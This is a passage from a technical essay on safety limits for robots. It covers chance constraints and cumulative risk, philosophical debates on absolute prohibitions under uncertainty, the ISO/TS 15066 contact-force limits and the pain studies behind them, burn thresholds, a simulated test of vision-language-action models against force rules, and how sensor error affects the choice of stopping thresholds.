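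Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such knowledge, because it adjusts the margin while the robot works:

new δ = old δ + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how fast δ changes. With a target of 0.05 and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers δ by 0.0095, which widens the margin. Each success raises δ by 0.0005. The two effects cancel at 19 successes per miss, which is the intended success rate of 95%.

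Zhou and colleagues combined this rule with control barrier functions in simulated robots whose motion noise could change over time. The resulting guarantee covers only the long-run average success rate. If a floor suddenly becomes wet, the robot may miss several times in a row before the margin is wide enough, and later successes that restore the average do not protect a person who was standing nearby during those misses.

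### How small risks add up

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation per action sounds small, but a working robot performs many actions. If each has an independent probability p of breaking the limit, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A robot that acts once every ten seconds performs that many actions in about 28 hours. To hold the total risk to 1% over the same 10,000 actions, the risk per action must be about 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

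Dividing the total this way is safe even when the risks are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Dependence does change how violations are distributed. If they come mainly from a biased sensor, one robot in a fleet may break its limit hundreds of times while most of the others never do.

The same problem affects detection. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an AI model to infer rules from camera images, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. A control barrier function then enforces the rules, and the robot must stay in the safe set with at least a stated probability.

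If the system fails to detect a hazard in one image, it will probably fail in the next one too, so ten images are not ten independent chances to detect it. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore set aside part of the allowed risk for scenes that the model cannot interpret at all, and assume a cautious detection rate for all other scenes.

A robot that keeps changing its plan can exceed its allowed risk without ever choosing a plan that does. In an example from Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, a robot may follow only paths with a collision risk of up to 30%. It takes a path on which the risk is concentrated at the first obstacle. Once past it, the robot switches to a bolder route through the remaining obstacles, again with a risk of 30%. Each plan was acceptable when the robot chose it, but the chance of a collision over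 the whole trip is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

Axelrod and colleagues propose a risk budget for the robot's whole lifetime. The risk it has already taken, plus the risk in its current plan, must stay below a fixed total, and getting past an obstacle unharmed does not restore any of the budget. A stated probability of safety therefore covers the robot's lifetime rather than each step. A 99% chance of respecting a limit over ten years is excellent for many tasks, but the same chance at each step would be useless for a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

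### Absolute prohibitions in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about rules such as "never kill an innocent person". Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how an absolute rule applies to someone who does not know whether an act would break it.

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) considers how an absolute rule could apply to acts that only might break it. If the rule forbids every act that has any chance of breaking it, it forbids nearly everything, since even driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. If it forbids only acts that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to forbid any act whose probability of breaking the rule is above a certain cut-off, no matter how much good the act would do.

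A robot's force limit requires the same choice of cut-off. A robot that tolerated no risk of exceeding the limit could never touch anyone, while one that stopped only when it was certain of a violation would hardly ever stop. A chance constraint sets the cut-off between these extremes as a maximum acceptable probability of exceeding the limit.

Any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and Jackson and Smith argue that cut-offs also lead to contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The rule permits shooting a murderer but absolutely forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger they pose.

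Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being unaware. The rule then permits each shooting on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

If the rule applied to each shot separately, it would permit killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with a single bullet that passes through both. Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose between limiting the risk of each action and limiting the total risk.

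In one of several replies surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) apply the cut-off to each person at risk. Neither skier faces more than a 6% chance of wrongful death, so the rule permits both shots. For robots, this would mean limiting the risk to each person instead of the total risk the robot poses.

Huemer objects that a rule forbidding only risks above a cut-off would require exposing many people to risks just below it rather than one person to a risk just above it, even if that made it certain that someone would be hurt. Risks can also accumulate for one person, such as a patient whom the same robot lifts every day.

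Other philosophers do without a fixed cut-off. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) give a violation a very large negative value and put a ceiling on the value of everything else. If saving lives can never count for more than 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10% of doing so. The rule therefore holds in clear cases, but below that level of risk it allows the trade-offs that an absolute limit is supposed to rule out.

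Hansson (2003) asks instead whether the risk is part of a fair social system that also benefits the person exposed. This is close to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ties tolerable risk to society's current values. Hansson's criterion doesn't give engineers a number, but it explains why a hospital patient might reasonably accept a risk from a lifting robot that a passer-by, who gains nothing from the robot, would not.

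Another reply limits the absolute rule to what a person intends. Pilots may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but they know whether they intend it to. Huemer answers that people may have unconscious intentions. He adds that the reply does not help someone who intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent, as in the case of the skiers. The reply works better for machines, because engineers can inspect the code that decides which commands to block.

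### Blocking a command and controlling a temperature

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, draws this distinction for buildings. Ghoroghi imagines AI agents that represent a building's owner, its tenants and the electricity grid, and that jointly control the building's heating and cooling. The agents share a constitution, a set of machine-readable rules. Separate software, the verifier, uses a physical model of the building to check every command before it reaches the equipment.

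If the verifier refuses a command, the command does not run. After an approval, a room may still pass its temperature limit because of something the imperfect model leaves out. Ghoroghi writes that "the state constraint is met only with the confidence declared". The building therefore needs a safe schedule to fall back on after a refusal, and someone has to keep measuring the temperature after an approval.

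Ghoroghi gives the example of an office on a summer afternoon, where no occupied room may exceed 28 °C. The model's predictions are accurate to within 1.2 °C with 95% confidence, a figure chosen for illustration. The grid's agent requests that the building use less power, and the operator's agent proposes reducing the cooling. The model predicts a peak of 27.5 °C. The verifier adds the 1.2 °C margin, gets 28.7 °C and rejects the proposal. The operator's agent then proposes cooling the building in advance, which lowers the predicted peak to 26.7 °C. Adding the margin gives 27.9 °C, so the verifier accepts.

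If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the accepted plan still has just under a 2% chance of exceeding 28 °C and about a 30% chance of exceeding 27 °C, the comfort limit that the tenants' agent has agreed to for the afternoon. The verifier applies no margin to the 27 °C limit because the parties to the agreement can price the risk between themselves. The 28 °C limit protects people who had no say, including those especially vulnerable to heat, so the constitution requires more certainty that the plan will stay within it.

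The 95% is hard to check near 28 °C, where it matters most because the verifier has to decide whether to refuse a command. The verifier can compare its prediction with the measured temperature only if the command was approved and run. Most of the data on the model's errors therefore comes from ordinary temperatures and may be a poor guide to its errors near 28 °C. Ghoroghi suggests rerunning refused plans on a more detailed model with the weather and occupancy that actually occurred, and studying the errors of approved plans that came close to the limit.

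## Whether the numbers mark the point of harm

A force trip that reliably holds an arm to 140 N protects people only if 140 N is the right limit. That figure, used for a person's hand in the stiffness example, comes from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. Its contact limits are in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance.

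ISO has since moved the specification's content into ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the main robot standard that covers the workplace. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union recognised the new standard in September 2026. Machines that follow it are now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers.

### Limits for each part of the body

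The limits depend on the kind of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, which cannot move away. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that can recoil. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the force limits for clamping, along with the stiffness and mass that the specification assumes for each region. These are some of them:

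| Body region | Force limit when clamped | Stiffness | Effective mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

For transient contact, the limits for the hand and back are twice as high, at 280 N and 420 N. People generally tolerate more force when it lasts only a moment.

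The same force also hurts more when it acts on a smaller area, so there are separate limits on pressure. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how the two fit together. If p is the pressure limit, F the force limit and A the area of contact, then

permitted force = p × A or F, whichever is smaller

Suppose the pressure limit is 200 N/cm² and the force limit is 140 N. A rounded edge that touches a quarter of a square centimetre of skin may press with at most 50 N. Above 0.7 cm², the force limit applies, however large the area. *From Head to Toe* (Elkmann, 2019) notes that sharp contacts are not allowed at all. A force trip set at 140 N enforces the force limit but not the pressure limit, because it doesn't measure the contact area.

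### The people in the pain studies

The limits come from studies of pain, since researchers can press on volunteers until it hurts but can hardly go on to injure them. This approach rests on the assumption that pain begins at a lower load than even a mild injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, a study of 90 Korean men.

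The pressure limits for clamping come from a University of Mainz study described in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A device pressed a probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until the person felt pain. On the pad of the index finger, the median pain threshold was 58 N. The most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 N or more. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N.

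Turning such a spread into one limit requires choosing a percentile. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, another study with volunteers, uses the third quartile as the representative value, citing ISO/TS 15066. Three quarters of the people tested have a pain threshold below that value, so a robot that presses exactly at the limit would cause at least slight pain to most of them.

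Pain is not the same as injury, though. The Mainz researchers made 12,047 measurements and found 16 small bruises, in 10 people. DGUV concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people at the places tested. But the pressing stopped at each person's own threshold. A robot with one fixed limit would press a sensitive person well beyond that point, so the low number of bruises is not direct evidence about the limit.

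*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* measured both when pain began and the most pain its subjects could bear. Pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and reached the bearable maximum above them. Very few subjects had even minor bruises afterwards. For healthy adults, then, the limits seem to lie between the start of pain and the start of injury.

According to Behrens and Pliske, most of the limits were provisional when ISO published them, because nobody had a complete set of measurements. Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF, tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019 and collected about 29,000 results. The subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles in advance. To imitate clamping, a researcher turned a crank that pushed a rod against the body, and the subject released it with a switch. A pendulum imitated impacts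 by striking the same place harder each time until the subject said "stop".

Limits calculated from these tests can be higher or lower than the provisional ones. For the back of a clamped hand, the new limit is about 150 N instead of 140 N. For a clamped abdomen, it is about 60 N instead of 110 N.

Both research groups tested healthy people. The Fraunhofer study included only adults and adolescents of working age, and physicians excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. Neck muscles were not tested, because a load there could affect nerves that control vital functions. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

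The standard (ISO, 2025) also excludes consumer products, healthcare, and places open to the public or to adults who are not working there. Makers of a household robot can still use the 140 N limit, but they cannot cite the standard as evidence that the limit is safe for a toddler or a frail 85-year-old. The studies left out many of the people a general-purpose robot would meet at home.

### A speed limit from the energy of a collision

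An impact may be over before a force trip can react, so the specification turns each transient force limit into a speed limit. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, set out the derivation. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of

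E = F² / 2k

The energy available in the collision depends on the relative speed v and on both masses:

E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. The combined value μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either. It accounts for recoil, since a light hand that the robot knocks aside absorbs less energy than one that stays put. If all the available energy goes into compressing the body part, the two energies are equal, and

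v = F / √(μk)

For a free hand, F is 280 N, k is 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and m_H is 0.6 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 12 kg, the reduced mass is 0.571 kg, so

v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

At that speed, the collision energy is about 0.52 joules, close to the 0.49 joules that SARA shield allows for a blunt blow to the hand. The force limit for the back is higher, but the same robot may strike someone's back at only 0.74 m/s because the back is much heavier than the hand and recoils less.

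Benzi and colleagues argue that the formula is too cautious. It assumes a completely inelastic collision, in which all the available energy goes into the body, whereas in most real impacts some of it goes back into the robot. The specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass is also crude:

m_R = half the mass of all moving parts + the load

This rule gives an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load an effective mass of 12 kg in every pose. But an arm's resistance to being stopped depends on its pose and the direction of the blow, and it is often lower than the rule suggests. For one Franka arm, the rule gives 5.54 kg, while a calculation from the arm's dynamics gives 2.9 kg.

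How much an error in the robot's effective mass matters depends on which body part the robot hits. If the true effective mass is 6 kg instead of 12, the permitted speed for contact with the back rises by a third, from 0.74 to 0.98 m/s. For a free hand, it rises only from 1.35 to 1.38 m/s, because the hand's small mass largely determines the result.

Engineers have proposed ways to recover some of the lost speed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use a controller that makes the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter. Benzi and colleagues limit the arm's energy directly, so they need no estimate of its mass. Their software gives the controller an energy budget. Speeding up the arm uses up the budget, braking restores it, and the controller cannot accelerate the arm further when none is left. They have tested this method only in simulation.

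The stiffness values are uncertain too. DGUV's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* reports that a correct assessment required new values, which researchers derived from the Fraunhofer tests. If a body part is twice as stiff as the specification assumes, the permitted speed should be 29% lower, so correcting the formula won't always let robots move faster.

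### A brief blow to a trapped hand

Suppose a robot arm comes down on a hand resting on a table, detects the contact and springs back within a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification does not make clear which limit applies. An early definition classifies contacts by whether the body part can recoil. This hand cannot, so the contact is quasi-static and the limit is 140 N. A later definition also considers how long the contact lasts. This contact is brief, which suggests that it is transient and the limit is 280 N.

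The choice also affects the speed formula. For the 12 kg robot, an engineer who treats the contact as an ordinary transient one calculates 1.35 m/s. One who recognises that the table prevents the hand from recoiling sets its mass to infinity, so that the reduced mass equals the robot's full 12 kg:

v = 280 / √(12 × 75,000) ≈ 0.30 m/s

Applying the 140 N limit in the same formula would halve the speed to 0.15 m/s. The highest of these speeds is nine times the lowest, for the same robot and the same hand. According to Elkmann's summary, the specification does not allow a robot to clamp someone at high speed, which suggests that the highest figure is wrong. But a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria, which Kirschner and colleagues quote, describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, and an installer could read that as permission for high-speed clamping.

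To find out what force each reading leads to, Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that imitates a trapped hand. They used the formula with an infinite hand mass and a limit of 280 N, then set speeds about 8% below the result. Each arm struck the device at a central position in its workspace and at one farther out:

| Arm | Speed | Peak force, central position | Peak force, outer position |
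| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Only three of the eight forces were within 280 N, and none was within 140 N. The researchers did not test the speeds for a freely recoiling hand, about 1.25 m/s, because they expected forces above the 500 N that the device could withstand.

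With a more accurate mass estimate for the Franka arm, 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg, the formula allowed a higher speed, 0.55 m/s, and the forces rose to 413 N and 347 N. The specification's overestimate had apparently been compensating for factors the formula leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues list some of them: how sensitively the arm detects contact, the force at which it reacts, and how far it travels while braking.

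They also tested contact with the back and concluded that the formula is usually too cautious there, because most of the forces were well below 420 N. Their own figures make this doubtful. With their values for the Techman arm's mass and for the back, the formula permits about 0.76 m/s, but they list a speed of 0.46 m/s. At that speed the formula predicts roughly 256 N, and the device measured 443 N and 354 N. If they used the listed speeds, the forces were low because the arm moved slowly, and the formula underestimated them here too.

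Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring forces instead of calculating them, and using separate words for whether a body part can recoil and how long the contact lasts. But measuring is slow. Finding a safe speed for one position and one body part took about 50 minutes. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the installer has to repeat the work whenever the task changes. The researchers suggest shortening the process with maps of the forces that each robot arm produces at different speeds and positions.

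According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 standard classifies contacts by whether the person can get away. By that description, the hand on the table is in quasi-static contact, so the stricter limit applies.

### Burns depend on time and material

A temperature limit has the same difficulty with time, and the material matters as well. ISO 13732-1, the international standard on burns from hot surfaces, gives thresholds for the surface temperature at which a burn begins. Unlike the force limits, they mark the start of injury instead of pain:

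| Contact time | Bare metal | Plastic or wood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 51 °C | 60 °C |
| 10 minutes | 48 °C | 48 °C |
| 8 hours or more | 43 °C | 43 °C |

For a touch of one second, the threshold for smooth, bare metal is about 65 to 70 °C.

Metal burns at lower temperatures because it delivers heat to the skin faster. When two thick materials touch, the temperature where they meet is at first

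T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂) / (e₁ + e₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are their starting temperatures, and e₁ and e₂ measure how readily each gives up or absorbs heat. Aluminium's e is roughly 20 times the value for skin, and a hard plastic's is about half the value for skin. If skin at 33 °C touches a surface at 65 °C, the temperature at the point of contact is therefore about 63 °C for aluminium but 44 °C for plastic. Over several minutes, the difference between materials disappears, because even plastic has time to warm the skin.

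A single cut-off temperature cannot suit all these cases. A metal housing at 60 °C is unlikely to burn someone who brushes against it, but it can burn someone who guides the arm by hand for a minute. A limit of 43 °C would cover every contact time and material in the table, but a robot in a warm workshop might then spend much of the day cooling down.

The choice of contact time also depends on whether people can pull away. Most people let go of a hot surface almost at once, so designers can plan for a short touch. A person whose hand is caught under the arm cannot pull away, and neither meeting the one-second threshold nor staying within a force limit would prevent a burn.

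### A hand limit on a stove button

Researchers have begun to apply the limits for human contact to AI-driven robots in simulation. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, October 2026) describes a tool that checks a simulated robot against written rules about force, position and other quantities. In one test, two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, had to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50.

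Mensah and Kress-Gazit then checked the successful runs against a limit of 140 N on any contact force, citing ISO/TS 15066. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded it in 42 runs and π0.5 in 47, every time while one of the robot's fingers was pressing the stove button.

As a measure of harm to people, all 89 violations were false alarms, because the simulated robot was pressing a button rather than a hand. A real arm set to stop at 140 N would have halted in most of these runs and left the task unfinished. The button's maker could probably have said whether 200 N would damage it.

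The result shows that a VLA can complete a task reliably while pressing far harder than a person's hand should have to bear. The success measure did not include force, so a developer who looked only at success rates would have seen two nearly perfect models. Those scores give no reason to think either model would have pressed more gently if someone's finger had been on the button. The exact forces are less informative because they depend on how the simulator represents hard surfaces.

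Most of the violations were brief, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a second rule. The force f must always stay below 280 N, and if it rises above 140 N, it must fall below 140 N again within half a second. They wrote both rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. It gives each rule a score, which is positive when the robot obeys the rule and negative when it does not:

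- original rule: 140 − f
- new rule: the smaller of 280 − f and the highest value of 140 − f in the last half second

If the robot presses with a steady 200 N, the original rule's score drops to −60 at once. Under the new rule, the score stays positive for the first half second, because the force was below 140 N less than half a second earlier, and then drops to −60.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
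| Successful runs | 49 | 50 |
| Broke the original rule | 42 | 47 |
| Broke the new rule | 15 | 12 |
| … by pressing too long | 14 | 9 |
| … only by a spike above 280 N | 1 | 3 |

The time condition removed about 70% of the violations and separated long, hard presses from momentary ones, which helps a developer decide which runs to look at. It is harder to use as a limit on a real robot, because a protective device would have to start releasing the pressure before the half second was over, without knowing whether the force was about to fall by itself.

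The new rule also follows the looser reading of ISO/TS 15066 in the dispute over trapped hands. It allows up to 280 N for half a second whether or not the thing under the robot's finger can recoil. A person's finger caught between the robot and the stove button could not recoil, so under the stricter reading its limit would be 140 N from the first moment, and the brief presses the new rule permits would be violations again.

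## Whether the robot can tell when it has reached a limit

A robot must rely on a force reading to enforce whichever limit applies to a trapped finger, and no reading is exact. An arm that computes a force of 138 N might be pressing with 130 N or 150 N. Taking more readings reduces some errors but not others, so the cause of an error matters as much as its size.

### Sources of error in a force reading

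Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification* gives the force sensor in the robot arm's wrist a range of 50 N in each direction, a precision of 3.5 N and an accuracy of 4.0 N. For the larger UR10e, *UR10e technical details* (2020) lists a range of 100 N, a precision of 5.0 N and an accuracy of 5.5 N. Precision usually means how much repeated readings scatter, or noise, and accuracy means how far they are from the true value. Neither range reaches 140 N, the limit for a clamped hand, so these figures don't cover a force that large.

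A force estimate is rarely zero even when nothing touches the arm, because the model of the arm is imperfect and its sensors are noisy. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) gives this as the reason a collision check needs a threshold. Engineers typically choose the threshold by recording the estimate while the arm moves freely. From the recording they can work out how often a given threshold would cause a false stop, but not how many real contacts the check would miss, because the recording contains no contacts.

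Friction adds error when an arm infers torque from motor current. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) compared this method with a torque sensor by hanging known weights of 0.1 to 1 kg from a lever on a motor. The sensor's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.032 newton-metres. The error of the estimate from motor current was 0.164 newton-metres, about five times as large. The motor had little gearing, so an arm with heavier gears would probably do worse.

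The force error that results from a given torque error depends on the lever arm. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a force estimator on a Franka Research 3 had a mean torque error of 0.665 newton-metres. That corresponds to a force error of 1.3 N with a lever arm of half a metre and 6.7 N with one of 10 cm. The researchers could not cover the arm in force sensors, so they compared the estimate with the arm's own torque readings. This comparison would not have revealed errors in the readings themselves.

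A wrongly entered payload biases the force estimate by about 10 N per kilogram of error, as in the earlier case of a tool weight that was 2 kg too low. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) tested estimators on a walking robot with an arm, and a load missing from the model left a constant offset in the standard ones. Movement can make force estimates much worse. In a separate test, while the robot trotted, the standard estimators' errors in two collisions were between 88% and 102% of the force. The paper's own method reduced the errors to 31% and 18%, which is still a lot for a safety limit.

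Grippers and fingertips also have errors. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) reports hysteresis, meaning the force depends on whether the gripper is tightening or loosening. When commanded to apply 5 N, the gripper was within 5% of that force while tightening but applied only 4.06 N while loosening. Calibrating it in both directions brought the mean error to within 7%. The Franka Hand, a commercial gripper, applied about 1 N less than commanded at 32 and 35 N.

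*GeoDEx* (2025) reports that touch sensors in the fingertips can keep registering up to 0.2 N after contact ends, and are off by 0.1 to 0.5 N when the contact is partial or at an angle. The error also differs from one fingertip to the next. *Tacinf* (2026) concludes that a single fingertip sensor's output cannot be treated as the true force. It adds the readings from both fingers and uses the sum only to compare trends.

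Some of the largest errors come from heat. *Temperature Compensation Method of Six-Axis Force/Torque Sensor Using Gated Recurrent Unit* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a 45-gram sensor for the feet of walking robots. The sensor measures force through small changes in reflected infrared light, and it warms up quickly because it weighs so little. When the researchers warmed it by 10 °C over about 200 seconds with no load, its vertical force reading had an RMS error of 160 N. The sensor's range is 2,000 N, but that error is larger than the force limit for a clamped hand. A small neural network that predicted the drift from the last ten temperature readings reduced the error to about 5 N.

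Kim and colleagues then mounted the sensor on a four-legged robot, which stood for 20 minutes at a time on ice at −20 °C and on a plate at 70 °C. For one foot, the correction reduced the error in vertical force from 26 N to 2.7 N. They measured the true force with a commercial sensor chosen for its low sensitivity to temperature.

Sensor readings also arrive late. *Collaborative Object Transportation Using MAVs via Passive Force Control* (2016) timed the delay on a flying robot that hit a wall at about 1.2 m/s. Its software detected the collision 17 ms after the impact, and a robot moving at that speed would travel about 20 mm in that time. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a UR10e robot arm had 11 pressure-sensing pads that the researchers could read about 30 times a second. A new contact might therefore go unread for 33 ms, during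 which an arm moving at 250 mm/s covers 8 mm.

Finally, contact can happen where no sensor measures it. A wrist sensor registers only forces on the hand and tool, so it misses an elbow pinning someone against a table. Torque sensors in the joints respond to contact anywhere along the arm beyond them, as the survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) explains, but using them to detect contact requires an accurate model of the arm's weight and inertia.

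Joint sensors also may not distinguish a hard push from a soft one. If only one joint lies between the contact and the base, a torque of 20 newton-metres could come from a force of 100 N applied 20 cm from the joint or 40 N applied at 50 cm. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) found that its analytical method needs at least three joint sensors between the contact and the base to recover both the force and its position, because with fewer, many combinations of the two fit the readings equally well. With enough sensors, the errors were below 0.5 N and 1 cm, apart from a spike at the moment of impact.

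### Temperature readings

Thermometers are far more accurate than force sensors. The chip that Kim and colleagues used is accurate to 0.08 °C, a tiny error compared with the 9 °C difference between the burn thresholds for metal and plastic after a minute of contact. Larger errors come from where the thermometer sits and how quickly heat reaches it.

In the heating test, the temperature rose by about 0.05 °C per second, so a thermometer that takes 20 seconds to respond would read about 1 °C low, more than 12 times the chip's stated error. A thermometer inside the motor may also be many degrees warmer or cooler than the part of the casing that someone touches. Software that estimates temperature from electric current can be even further off. In the earlier case of a motor in a hot workshop, the estimate was at least 20 °C too low.

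### Setting a threshold for a 140 N limit

Suppose the hard limit on force is 140 N and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 N, similar to the precision listed for the UR10e. If engineers also set the threshold at 140 N and the arm presses with exactly 140 N, half the readings fall below the threshold, so a check that uses a single reading misses the contact half the time.

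Now suppose the sensor also reads 10 N low. The readings then centre on 130 N, and a reading exceeds 140 N only if noise adds more than two standard deviations, so the check misses about 98% of the time.

To catch 99.9% of cases, the engineers have to lower the threshold by the largest bias they expect plus 3.09 standard deviations of noise:

threshold = 140 − 10 − 3.09 × 5 ≈ 114.5 N

The guard band is the remaining 25.5 N. It has a cost, because some jobs need the arm to push hard. If a job requires a push of 110 N, an unbiased sensor will falsely stop it on about 18% of readings. This table shows how the two errors trade off, again for single readings:

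| Threshold | True 140 N missed, no bias | True 140 N missed, sensor 10 N low | 110 N push stopped, no bias | 110 N push stopped, sensor 10 N high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 N | 50% | 98% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 130 N | 2% | 50% | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 124.5 N | 0.1% | 14% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 114.5 N | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 18% | 86% |

No threshold in the table keeps both error rates low for every possible bias. To limit each kind of error to at most one in a thousand readings, engineers need a guard band on each side of the threshold. The hardest permitted push is then 114.5 − 25.5 = 89 N, so the robot cannot do the 110 N job, even though 110 N is well within the limit. A sensor with half the noise and half the bias would allow a push of about 115 N under the same limit, which is enough for the job.

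A working robot takes many readings, which changes both error rates. If a push lasts for ten readings with independent noise, and any one of them can stop the arm, a check set at 140 N misses a true 140 N push only about once in a thousand times. But if the sensor reads 10 N low, the check still misses 79% of these pushes. The extra readings also make false stops more common. With the threshold at 114.5 N, they raise the chance of stopping the 110 N push from 18% to 86%.

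### What averaging can and cannot do

Engineers can instead average the readings before comparing them with the threshold. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of one reading. Averaging 25 readings reduces noise of 5 N to 1 N. The threshold can then rise to 140 − 10 − 3.09 ≈ 127 N, and the 110 N push almost never causes a false stop, even if the sensor reads 10 N high.

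Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so the new threshold still includes the full 10 N.

Averaging also adds delay. A sensor that takes 500 readings a second needs about 50 ms to collect 25 of them. While the force is rising, their average lags about 24 ms behind the latest reading. In the earlier example of an arm advancing at 20 mm/s, the force rose by 200 N per second against soft tissue, so the average would be about 5 N too low. Against bone, with a stiffness of 60 N per millimetre, the force would rise by 1,200 N per second and the average would be about 29 N too low. In a fast, hard contact, averaging can cause a larger error than the noise it removes.

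### Actions that are safe for every possible state

A threshold takes effect only once a reading reaches it. The control barrier functions described earlier slow the robot down as it approaches a limit, but the basic version assumes the robot's state estimate is exact. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) removes this assumption with a filter that allows an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the reading.

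In the earlier force example, the arm presses on a hand with an estimated 100 N under a limit of 140 N, and the ordinary filter allows a speed of 20 mm/s, because 10 × v ≤ 5 × 40. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 10 N, the true force could be anywhere from 90 to 110 N. The worst case is 110 N, so the condition becomes

10 × v ≤ 5 × (140 − 100 − 10), so v ≤ 15 mm/s

The arm moves more slowly at every reading and stops advancing when the reading reaches 130 N. If the true force is 10 N higher than the reading, the arm stops advancing at a true force of exactly 140 N.

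For most robots, it is too slow or too difficult to check every possible state separately. Dean and colleagues therefore check the condition only at the estimate and subtract a penalty large enough to cover all the others:

rate of change of h under u − ε × (a + b × ‖u‖) ≥ −α × h

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. The constants a and b measure how much the terms of the original condition can change between nearby states. The penalty is larger for large actions because a robot that is wrong about its state may also be wrong about what a strong push will do. In the force example, the speed of the arm has the same effect at every force, so b is zero, a is 5, and the penalty is 5 × 10 = 50. This gives the same limit of 15 mm/s.

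The proof requires that the same state always produce the same reading, so it covers bias but not random noise. It also requires that each reading correspond to only one state. A single joint sensor does not meet this requirement, because a hard push near the joint and a softer one farther away can produce the same torque.

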